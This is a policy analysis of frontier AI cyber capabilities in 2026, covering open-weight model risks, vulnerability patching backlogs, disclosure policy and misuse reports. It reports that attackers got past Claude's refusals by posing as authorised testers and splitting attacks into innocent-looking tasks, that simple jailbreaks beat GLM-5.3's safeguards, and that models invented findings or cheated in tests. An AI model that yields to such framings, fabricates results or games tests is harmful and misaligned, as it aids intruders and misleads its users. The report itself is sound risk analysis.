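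Others suspect that the real reason for the restrictions is a shortage of computing capacity. Anthropic was short of capacity in June. It planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, then charge extra until it had more capacity. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much to use as Fable 5, so Anthropic might have struggled to offer it to everyone in April regardless of the risks. But a shortage can't explain the later split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because they are the same model at the same price.

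## Releasing model weights openly

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add a classifier, close an account or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this to copies that other people hold. This mattered less when open-weight models were bad at hacking. But AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes an open-weight model that did about as well in simulated attacks as one Anthropic had restricted to partners in June.

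### What the developer gives up

Publishing weights creates a lasting risk of misuse because people can pass the files on and run them on private systems that nobody monitors, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but anyone with the weights can often undo this with further training. If the developer later publishes a safer version, an attacker can keep using the old one.

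Some recent models barely needed altering before they would help with attacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests, but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's finding about GLM-5.2 is consistent with this result. The percentages matter little for skilled attackers, who can retrain the model.

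The decision to release a model's weights should depend on what the model can do without safeguards, after someone has tried to make it more dangerous. The decision also has to remain right for years, because better tools can make an old model more capable.

Downloading a model is easier than running it. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 320 gigabytes, which fits on one server with several data-centre chips. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is almost nine times as large. Attackers can rent the hardware or pay a company that hosts the model. Such companies could run their own classifiers, but attackers would switch to a company that didn't.

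### What defenders gain

A bank can run an open-weight model on its own code without sending any of it to an AI company. The bank also doesn't risk the provider changing or withdrawing the model, as happened to Fable 5's customers in June. Users don't have to apply for access, which helps independent researchers and foreign hospitals that a vetting programme might turn away. Hugging Face relied on an open-weight model in July, when the safeguards on commercial models interfered with its investigation.

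Outsiders can choose how and for how long to study an open model because they don't depend on its developer for access. CAISI, for example, downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers. Evaluators of closed models, by contrast, sometimes get only three days of access.

Open models can also be much cheaper, for attackers as well as other users. AISI estimated that, at July list prices, one long attempt to attack a simulated network would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

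### Testing for the worst case

In August 2025, before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to make the most dangerous version of it that an attacker could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning. For cybersecurity, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the model on capture-the-flag puzzles, in an environment where the model could write and run code. For biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. It then compared the altered models with other open and closed models.

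The altered models did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the High threshold in both fields. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's internal safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High. OpenAI also examined whether the release would significantly advance open models' abilities in biology, and found that another open model already scored about as well on most tests. OpenAI released the original model and kept the altered versions private.

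OpenAI's trial was the right kind of test. OpenAI had better training methods than most attackers, so its failure to reach High was evidence that most attackers would fail too. Testing on puzzles was a weakness, because they are easier than attacking real software. A developer repeating the trial today should train the model to write exploits, then test it on flaws that became public after the model's training data ended.

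Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026. It had removed security-related material from two stages of the model's training but kept general coding tasks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company measured the effect. The model received source code, a short hint and a compiled program, and had to achieve arbitrary code execution using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version trained without the filtering solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the release version.

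The filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the filtered model would solve about 89% of the tasks within four attempts. The attacker would then need little more than one extra attempt to make up for the filtering. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the model may fail some of them however many attempts it gets.

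Moonshot's comparison also doesn't account for attackers who train the missing skills back in. Filtering and malicious fine-tuning work best together. The developer filters the data, then fine-tunes the model to measure how much effort it takes to restore the skills that filtering removed. If a few days of training bring the score back to 90%, the filtering has achieved very little.

### How far behind open models are

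In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It used 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. CAISI reached a similar result for GLM-5.2. In May, CAISI (2026) reported an eight-month gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but that figure covered general ability, not just hacking.

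Open models were still clearly weaker at writing exploits that month. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench. It achieved code execution with none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models averaged 20. Kimi K3 did complete AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, in one of ten attempts.

GLM-5.3 appeared in August and closed much of that gap. It built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), a difference small enough that it could easily be chance. But a broader index puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier, which would be before Mythos Preview (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The testing company Irregular also recorded successful multistage attacks by GLM-5.3, but caught the model breaking instructions in other tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight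 AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Anyone who runs such a model as an agent has to contain it without the developer's help.

AISI's December test compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first, Doing Life, as a small company network with real-time antivirus on every machine and weaker log-in methods disabled. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but ran Kimi as Moonshot had released it, and Kimi refused nothing. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi took over the network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Kimi also succeeded once on a harder version, which Mythos 5 nearly completed. Each success cost about $42.

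| Open-weight model | Similar closed model | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months, short tasks | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months, short tasks | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months, simulated networks | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Closed frontier of early 2026 | 6–7 months, index of cyber tests | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months to the release of the weights, simulated networks | AISI |

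Ten attempts are too few to establish that two models are equal, because with three successes in ten, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The networks also had no active defenders. But AISI did little to tune the open models in its July tests, and someone with the weights can tune them much more, so the gap could also be smaller than measured.

These comparisons use closed models with some or all of their safeguards turned off, and few attackers have access to such models. For an attacker without a good jailbreak, the best model available for hacking may already be an open one.

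Most defenders also had less time than the full gap, because Anthropic didn't open direct vetted access to Mythos models until October, and Moonshot released its weights within weeks of that.

GPT-6 Astra has completed Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's new networks, which neither Kimi nor Mythos 5 completed. If open-weight models remain 4 to 7 months behind closed ones, an open-weight model as capable as Astra will appear between January and April 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

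### Anthropic's forecast

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic predicted that "many other AI companies" would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release the models without safeguards against misuse.

The first such models came sooner. Judged by exploit writing, GLM-5.3 took less than three months, and on 29 September Fasano and colleagues wrote that comparable models "have now arrived". Anthropic was judging its own forecast, but AISI's test of Kimi K3.1 Pro independently supports that conclusion. Both Chinese models also lacked effective safeguards, as Anthropic had feared.

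The forecast's "many" is still unproven. There are three companies so far, OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot, and the broader index suggests that GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview only on some tasks. The forecast could still come true in full by June 2027, but defenders who planned on having at least six months were already too late.

### Delays, filters and proposed bans

Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of cyber risk. It let selected security partners evaluate the model for two weeks, then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is enough to find out what a model can do, but far too short for maintainers to patch the vulnerabilities it finds. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights after a similar delay following the model's launch, and relied mainly on filtering.

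Moonshot said it did not want open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Those models are a poor baseline because they come with safeguards, while users can remove any safeguards K3.1 Pro has. AISI calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model at this level, so its release extended what people can do without supervision.

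In October, Chinese authorities also proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates or mutates malware, and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The draft was still open for comment on 24 October. Its effect will depend heavily on whether a general-purpose model that can find vulnerabilities counts as a tool for finding them.

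The Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on 20 November about American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models. They proposed keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and developing American alternatives, according to The Record's November article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. These measures address American dependence on Chinese technology, but they would not stop criminals from downloading the same weights, and a strong American open model would give criminals another model to use.

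### The case for open release

*Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argues that defenders gain more than attackers when everyone has the same model, because defenders greatly outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation, so better tools change less for them. Saxe also points out that AI has been able to help with scams for years without transforming crime.

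Some evidence supports this view. Anthropic found that the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could identify the flaws and write the demonstration exploit described in the jailbreak report that led to Fable 5's recall. The US order therefore cut users off from Fable 5 while the same ability remained available in Kimi K2.7. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who favours open models, noted on 6 October that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it.

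The point about numbers is right for finding flaws, but repairs lag far behind discoveries. Until maintainers catch up, giving everyone a better way to find and exploit flaws helps attackers, who need only one. Saxe's point about skilled teams also has little bearing on the less skilled criminals who stand to gain most.

The lack of attributed attacks is weaker evidence than it seems, because investigators may never learn which model criminals used if they ran their own copy, whereas the developer of a hosted model has logs. Lambert has since become less certain, and *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October as the point when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. Those disclosures don't show that open models were to blame, since defenders also find and disclose flaws, often with closed models.

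Another argument for openness is that it helps prevent the concentration of power, which Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers the clearest reason for open models, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). The worry is reasonable when two American companies decide which of the world's defenders may use their best tools. It justifies keeping good open models available, but it doesn't require a developer to publish each new one within two weeks. A model that only equals existing open models adds little risk and can be released quickly. The first open model to reach a new level of exploit writing should be held back while maintainers repair the flaws it finds, although one company's delay achieves little if a rival publishes an equally capable model in the meantime.

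## Getting the discovered flaws fixed

Holding a model back helps only if people use the time to repair flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the programme's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. The work that follows discovery is now the slow part of software security, as finding flaws used to be.

### From finding to installed patch

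FreeBSD patched its 17-year-old flaw a week after Anthropic reported it. Few maintainers can work at that speed when reports arrive by the thousand. For the open-source flaws that Anthropic's models find, the work is divided like this:

| Step | Who does it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the flaw | Usually one of six outside security firms, which reproduces it | Limits how many reports Anthropic can send |
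| Remove duplicates | The same reviewers, who look for existing fixes | Part of the same review |
| Rate severity | The model, then the firm, then the maintainer | The maintainer's rating often comes with the public advisory |
| Reach the maintainer | The firm or Anthropic | From 2027, Anthropic aims to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply |
| Write and test a patch | The maintainer, sometimes starting from the model's suggestion | Two weeks on average for serious flaws, as of May |
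| Publish | The maintainer issues the patch, and Anthropic later releases the details | Within 90 days by default |
| Install | Whoever runs the software | From hours to never |

By November, the firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed. This figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so it overstates how many findings will lead to a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without this independent check, in some cases because maintainers asked for unreviewed findings.

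Duplicate findings are not always caught before they are reported. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some of its totals fell in November because many reported findings turned out to duplicate others. Some maintainers presumably spent time on the same flaw twice.

The severity ratings from Anthropic's model are less reliable than their 89% match with the company's contractors suggested in April. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's and maintainers' ratings of the same published findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severely. Maintainers usually know better whether an attacker can reach the faulty code. An exaggerated rating can delay the fix for a more dangerous flaw.

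Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the default deadline for maintainers from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with flaws reported on 1 January 2027. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days.

Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers with similar models can find the same flaws, because secrecy then protects users for less time. But the two-week average for patches is probably too optimistic, because it seems to cover only flaws that maintainers had already patched. In May, that was 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported. If Anthropic enforces the new deadlines strictly, it will publish many flaws that have no patch. Some users could then protect themselves by switching off the affected feature, but attackers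 would have the same information.

### How many flaws reach a patch

Anthropic's public dashboard covers its own scans of open-source software, which are separate from the partners' 10,000 findings. Its May update does not give the number of partner findings that have been patched. It does include some examples: Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and a Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

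| Stage (open-source flaws) | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed | 1,752 (those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | 1,587 (of those 1,752) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | – | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Installed | Not counted | Not counted |

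Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. Reported flaws without a known patch rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Even if Anthropic sent no more reports, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog at that pace.

The true pace of patching is probably somewhat better, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and some of the unchecked reports may not describe real flaws. But even if maintainers had written three times as many patches as Anthropic counted, they would have fixed fewer than half of the flaws it reported.

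Review is also a bottleneck, since most candidate flaws are still waiting for it. Anthropic could hire more reviewers, but that would mainly lengthen the maintainers' queue. Companies that repair their own code move much faster because they don't have to wait for a volunteer to read a report, understand it and agree to a change. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its scanning product Claude Security, customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

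Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Most maintainers were still within the 90-day window when he wrote, but the November figures largely support his first complaint. On the second, Anthropic now publishes a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding and reveals the details when the disclosure period ends.

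Garrity found that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while the ledger listed only 202. He also doubted the confirmation rate, because the ledger listed more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones. That comparison is weaker evidence, since Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the details and creates a new one. Eighteen of the published flaws already had patches before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that some reports waited in the queue too long.

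### What attackers learn from a patch

Attackers can locate a flaw from its patch by comparing the old and new versions of the program. If the new version adds a check on the length of a message, for example, the old one probably mishandles messages that are too long. Open-source projects publish both versions, so the comparison is easy.

The faster attackers turn a patch into an exploit, the more machines they can still attack. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that owners update 10% of the remaining vulnerable machines each day. If attackers need two weeks to build the exploit, about 23% of the machines are still vulnerable when they finish. If a model helps them finish in two days, 81% are still vulnerable.

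Hackers can now use AI to write exploits for newly discovered flaws within minutes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The article also cites a March finding by the security company Mandiant that patches arrived an average of seven days after exploits. That average can only cover exploited flaws, so it describes the ones that hurt people rather than the typical flaw.

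Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends patching internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available. Owners with too many patches to install should start with flaws that attackers are known to be using, then those most likely to be exploited in the next 30 days. Anthropic also delays publishing a flaw's full technical details, normally until about 45 days after a patch, or 30 days for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. The delay helps, although the patch itself is still visible.

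### The maintainers' side

Anthropic acknowledges that maintainers faced a flood of poor AI-written bug reports before its own arrived. Several told the company they had very little capacity left, and some asked it to slow down. By November, Anthropic had reported flaws to 680 projects, an average of about seven each, but some received many more. Its public list that month included 13 vulnerability records for wolfSSL, an encryption library, and 12 each for the office suite LibreOffice and the remote-desktop program FreeRDP.

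Even an accurate report takes work, because the maintainer has to reproduce the flaw, decide whether an attacker could use it, and write a fix that doesn't break anything else. The curl team, for example, had to examine all 45 reports that Anthropic's scanning service sent in November, and confirmed five vulnerabilities.

Good reports can help maintainers fix serious flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws fixed in Firefox in 2025. One of the flaws found in wolfSSL, which runs on billions of devices, would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website belongs to a bank. The wolfSSL maintainers have since fixed it.

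To help maintainers, Anthropic's disclosure policy says the company labels AI-generated findings, includes a suggested patch where it can, and tries to agree on a manageable pace before sending a project a large batch. Other finders should do the same, because maintainers have to handle reports from all of them.

Anthropic is also working with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers sort and process reports. Much of the other support from AI companies is credits for their models. Credits can help a maintainer draft a patch, but they don't pay for the hours needed to check it. Paying experienced reviewers and maintainers would probably do more to shorten the queue.

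Glasswing partners originally had to keep their findings inside the programme, a rule some of them had wanted. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had relaxed the rule after lawmakers and others argued smaller organisations were losing out. Partners may now warn maintainers and industry groups directly if they follow responsible-disclosure standards.

### The US clearinghouse

Several finders may report the same flaw, and the maintainers of a small project may not know which reports are urgent. A clearinghouse could combine duplicates and identify urgent reports before they reach maintainers. Section 2(d) of the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed the Treasury to form one within 30 days of 2 June 2026. Participation is voluntary. The Treasury had to consult the National Security Agency (NSA) and the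 Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), among others.

The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in mid-July and said it was already receiving and prioritising flaws, but gave no numbers. Reports arrive through a platform run by the CERT Coordination Center, a long-established team at Carnegie Mellon University. Engineers from government and industry then decide what to fix first, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) points out.

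A month after the launch, the experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive were doubtful. Katie Moussouris, who runs a vulnerability disclosure company, said that the Carnegie Mellon team lacked the funding for enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. Others expected most researchers to keep reporting flaws to maintainers first. IBM, the Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard have also each helped launch separate schemes. The experts were more hopeful about telling people which patches to install, because the government knows a lot about which industries hostile states and criminals are targeting, which maintainers usually don't know.

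Companies may also hesitate to report flaws. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) relays a lawyer's warning that reporting them could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. A 2015 law protects companies that share information about cyber threats, but it was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A senior official said in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew it. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, suggested that contracts with participants could offer some protection if the law lapsed.

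A central store of unpatched flaws is an obvious target for hackers. Bracken (2026), in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*, reports that members of Congress questioned bank regulators in December after a breach of a Treasury system. The Treasury manages Gold Eagle's clearinghouse, although the intake platform is at Carnegie Mellon and the article does not connect the breach to Gold Eagle. Gold Eagle could reduce the danger by deleting technical details once a maintainer has them.

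The other worry is that the government will use some of the flaws itself. The NSA both defends American systems and breaks into foreign ones. In 2015, it said it told US companies about more than 90% of the most serious flaws it found. But current and former officials told reporters that it often used the flaws first (The Japan Times, 2015). In *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2016) describes an attack tool that exposed passwords in certain Cisco firewalls, and argues that the flaw it exploited should have been fixed years earlier.

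AI could make this conflict worse. If models find ten times as many serious flaws, an agency that still discloses 90% of them will withhold ten times more than before. Semafor relays reports that the NSA is using Mythos for hacking, although eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* said it was unclear whether any agency had done so.

The agencies have a procedure, the vulnerabilities equities process, for deciding which flaws to disclose, but section 2(d) does not prohibit using a flaw reported to the clearinghouse. The risk is greatest for flaws that the government finds itself, because nobody else knows to ask about them. An outside finder can limit the risk by telling the maintainer before, or at the same time as, telling Gold Eagle, and by setting a publication date.

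### Patches and the release date

Release dates have depended only loosely on patch progress. According to CNN's Gold, some AI companies delayed wide release of their most advanced models so that key partners could patch first. But Anthropic never published a patch target that had to be met before release. In May and June it made general release depend on better safeguards, and it released Fable 5 on 9 June. According to the latest public figures at the time, 97 of 1,596 reported flaws (6%) had been patched.

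That was defensible, because strong safeguards prevent most customers from using the model to exploit the remaining flaws. Waiting for the patches would also have taken a very long time. From May to November, maintainers patched about 0.8% of the open reports each week. At that rate, a 12-week delay would get about 9% of them fixed. Maintainers seem to fix the worst flaws first, since 75 of the 97 patched by May were high or critical severity, so the delay would help more than fixing a random 9% would.

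Release decisions should give more weight to patches when safeguards offer less protection. Patches matter most when a developer releases open weights or wants to let many more users write exploits with a model.

In those cases, a developer could start the countdown to release only once a condition is met. For example, it might wait until every critical flaw that the model can exploit in the 50 most widely used programs has a patch, and then allow 30 days for installation (both numbers are illustrative). It should also set a latest release date, since one unresponsive maintainer could otherwise delay the release indefinitely. Maintainers should get the model well before that date, along with money for the extra work.

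## Reporting risks and misuse

A maintainer can repair a flaw with only the technical details. Customers, governments and security teams want to know how capable a model is, who is misusing it, and how much harm the misuse has done. Most of this information comes from the companies that sell the models.

### Where warnings come from

| Channel | Who writes it | Evidence | Main audience | What to check |
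|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | Its own tests, plus the outside results it includes | Customers, researchers, regulators | The version tested, the number of attempts, and which safeguards were on |
| Misuse report | The developer's investigators | Account records and contact with victims | Security teams, the public | How many targets became victims, and whether anyone else saw the same attack |
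| Agency advisory | Security agencies | Investigations and intelligence, often partly secret | People who run computer systems | Named cases, stated confidence, and whether the advice holds if the forecast is wrong |
| Private briefing | Company or government officials | Often unpublished tests | A few officials or companies | Whether the people briefed could test the model themselves |

A system card mostly describes tests run before release, so it provides evidence of what a model can do but little evidence of how people have used it. Results that embarrass the developer, such as the simulated supply-chain attacks in Astra's card, deserve the most weight, while reassuring results need more checking.

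The California Legislature's SB 53 now requires a developer to publish a transparency report, similar to a system card, before it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. But the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to a California State Assembly analysis. A developer could probably comply without stating how many attempts its model had at each test.

Developers can privately brief officials before a model's release, but the officials may be unable to check what they are told. Anthropic briefed CISA, the US cyber defence agency, on Mythos Preview's abilities. But CISA had no access to the model in late April, when the NSA was using it and CAISI was reportedly testing it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CISA could pass on Anthropic's warning to power plants and banks, but only without testing the claims itself.

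### The spying campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

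The operators chose the targets. Their software divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and gave them to copies of Claude. The operators claimed to work for security firms conducting authorised tests, to get past Claude's refusals. Claude explored the networks, exploited flaws, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. People approved the main steps, such as starting an exploit and choosing which data to take.

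Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the "tactical" work, but did not explain how it measured this. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. If the shorter times go together and the longer ones do too, the person supplied only 3% to 4% of the working time. Counting the time spent building the attack software would raise the human share. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building that software the hardest part of the operation. Klein also estimated that the campaign would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, which is a more useful figure than the percentage, though also a guess.

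Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work. The operators therefore had to check its results, which used up some of the time it saved them.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that help defenders recognise an attacker. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with organisations that have information-sharing agreements with it. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had really sped up or how often people had stepped in.

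Beaumont also objected that the techniques were all familiar and that security products can already detect them. Anthropic largely agreed that the tools were ordinary, but its main claim was that a model could operate them with little help. The confirmed break-ins support that claim if Anthropic's account of its own records is accurate. The attribution to China is harder for readers to judge. Klein mentioned working hours of nine to six and a pause on a Chinese holiday, both easy to fake, and said he could not disclose all the evidence.

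News coverage made the campaign sound more successful than it was. CyberScoop wrote that Anthropic had claimed breaches of at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had written that the group *targeted* roughly 30.

### Harm reported in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its main hacking cases include real victims:

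| Attackers | Reported harm | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Mail records from at least eight organisations; over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency | Ran much of the operation and rebuilt malware that security products had detected |
| Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Over a terabyte of data from one technology provider; data on about 200 customers of another company | Nearly all the work in the second theft |
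| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Student data from an education company; citizens' records from a Southeast Asian agency | Searched for new flaws around the clock |
| One French-speaking political activist | Access inside at least 14 of 42 targets; about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions | Helped write an exploit and a search tool for stolen personal data |
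| Russian-speaking criminal | About 26 gigabytes from one victim, followed by extortion attempts | Helped attack about 30 AI companies in four days |

These cases are much better evidence of harm than a test score, because people lost private data. They are weaker evidence of uplift, because criminals stole data on this scale before they had language models, and Anthropic has no comparison group of similar attackers working without AI. Anthropic looks instead at the speed, scale and depth of the attacks. In one case, the attackers went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

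More automation did not always mean more damage, as several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. Some of the apparent harm is only what the attackers said they could do. At an energy company, for example, they claimed they could control the charging current of customers' electric cars.

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers", but its cases better support a narrower conclusion, that AI lets a skilled person or a small team do work that used to take many people. One of the Chinese-speaking operators had been an intern at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. The Russian-speaking spies appear to belong to an established state group.

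Anthropic also writes that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. Yet the activist used a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress against at least four sites, and the Chinese-speaking group found unknown flaws in a major security product. Anthropic may mean that these flaws were new but of familiar kinds. That is little reassurance, because defenders still had no patch for them.

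The attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, all of which Anthropic offers to the public. Anthropic found no hacking misuse of Fable or the Mythos models. That is encouraging, but Fable was available for only about nine weeks of the period, from its release on 9 June to the end of August, excluding the June suspension. The findings also exclude any misuse Anthropic didn't notice. Some attackers used access keys stolen from its customers, and one mixed his requests with those of the keys' real owners to hide them.

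Outside evidence supports at least one case. In July 2026, Microsoft's threat intelligence team published its own report on CaptiveCrunch, its name for the Russian-speaking group's method of attacking hotel guests through compromised Wi-Fi. Anthropic also published network addresses and other indicators for several cases, which partly addresses Beaumont's complaint about the 2025 report. According to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, the report also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts.

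Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they can't show what misuse is usually like. For a broader sample, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware or other attack tools. The sample contains only accounts that Anthropic caught, so it may overrepresent careless attackers. The data also don't show how many of those tools harmed anyone.

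### Official warnings and the open letter

On 22 June 2026, the heads of six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued a joint warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicts that frontier models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the officials wrote. They asked business leaders to:

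1. cut unnecessary access and connections to the internet;
2. install patches faster;
3. deal with old systems that no longer receive updates;
4. strengthen log-ins and limit who can reach critical systems;
5. rehearse their response to a break-in.

The officials acknowledged that none of these actions is new. That is a strength, because each one helps against ordinary attackers even if the forecast is wrong. The officials gave much less evidence than advice, naming no model, attack or test and giving no probabilities. They may have had good secret evidence, but readers have to rely on the agencies' reputation. Readers also cannot tell whether CISA, whose acting director signed the statement, had by then tested the model it lacked access to in April.

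The British agency among them, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), had been more careful in an earlier forecast. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* says its judgements draw on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public information. The NCSC also graded its confidence. It judged that attackers were "almost certainly" using AI to improve existing methods, according to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*. It saw only a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 without much better defences, as Startups Magazine reported. In British intelligence assessments, "almost certainly" means a chance of at least 95% and "realistic possibility" means 40% to 50%.

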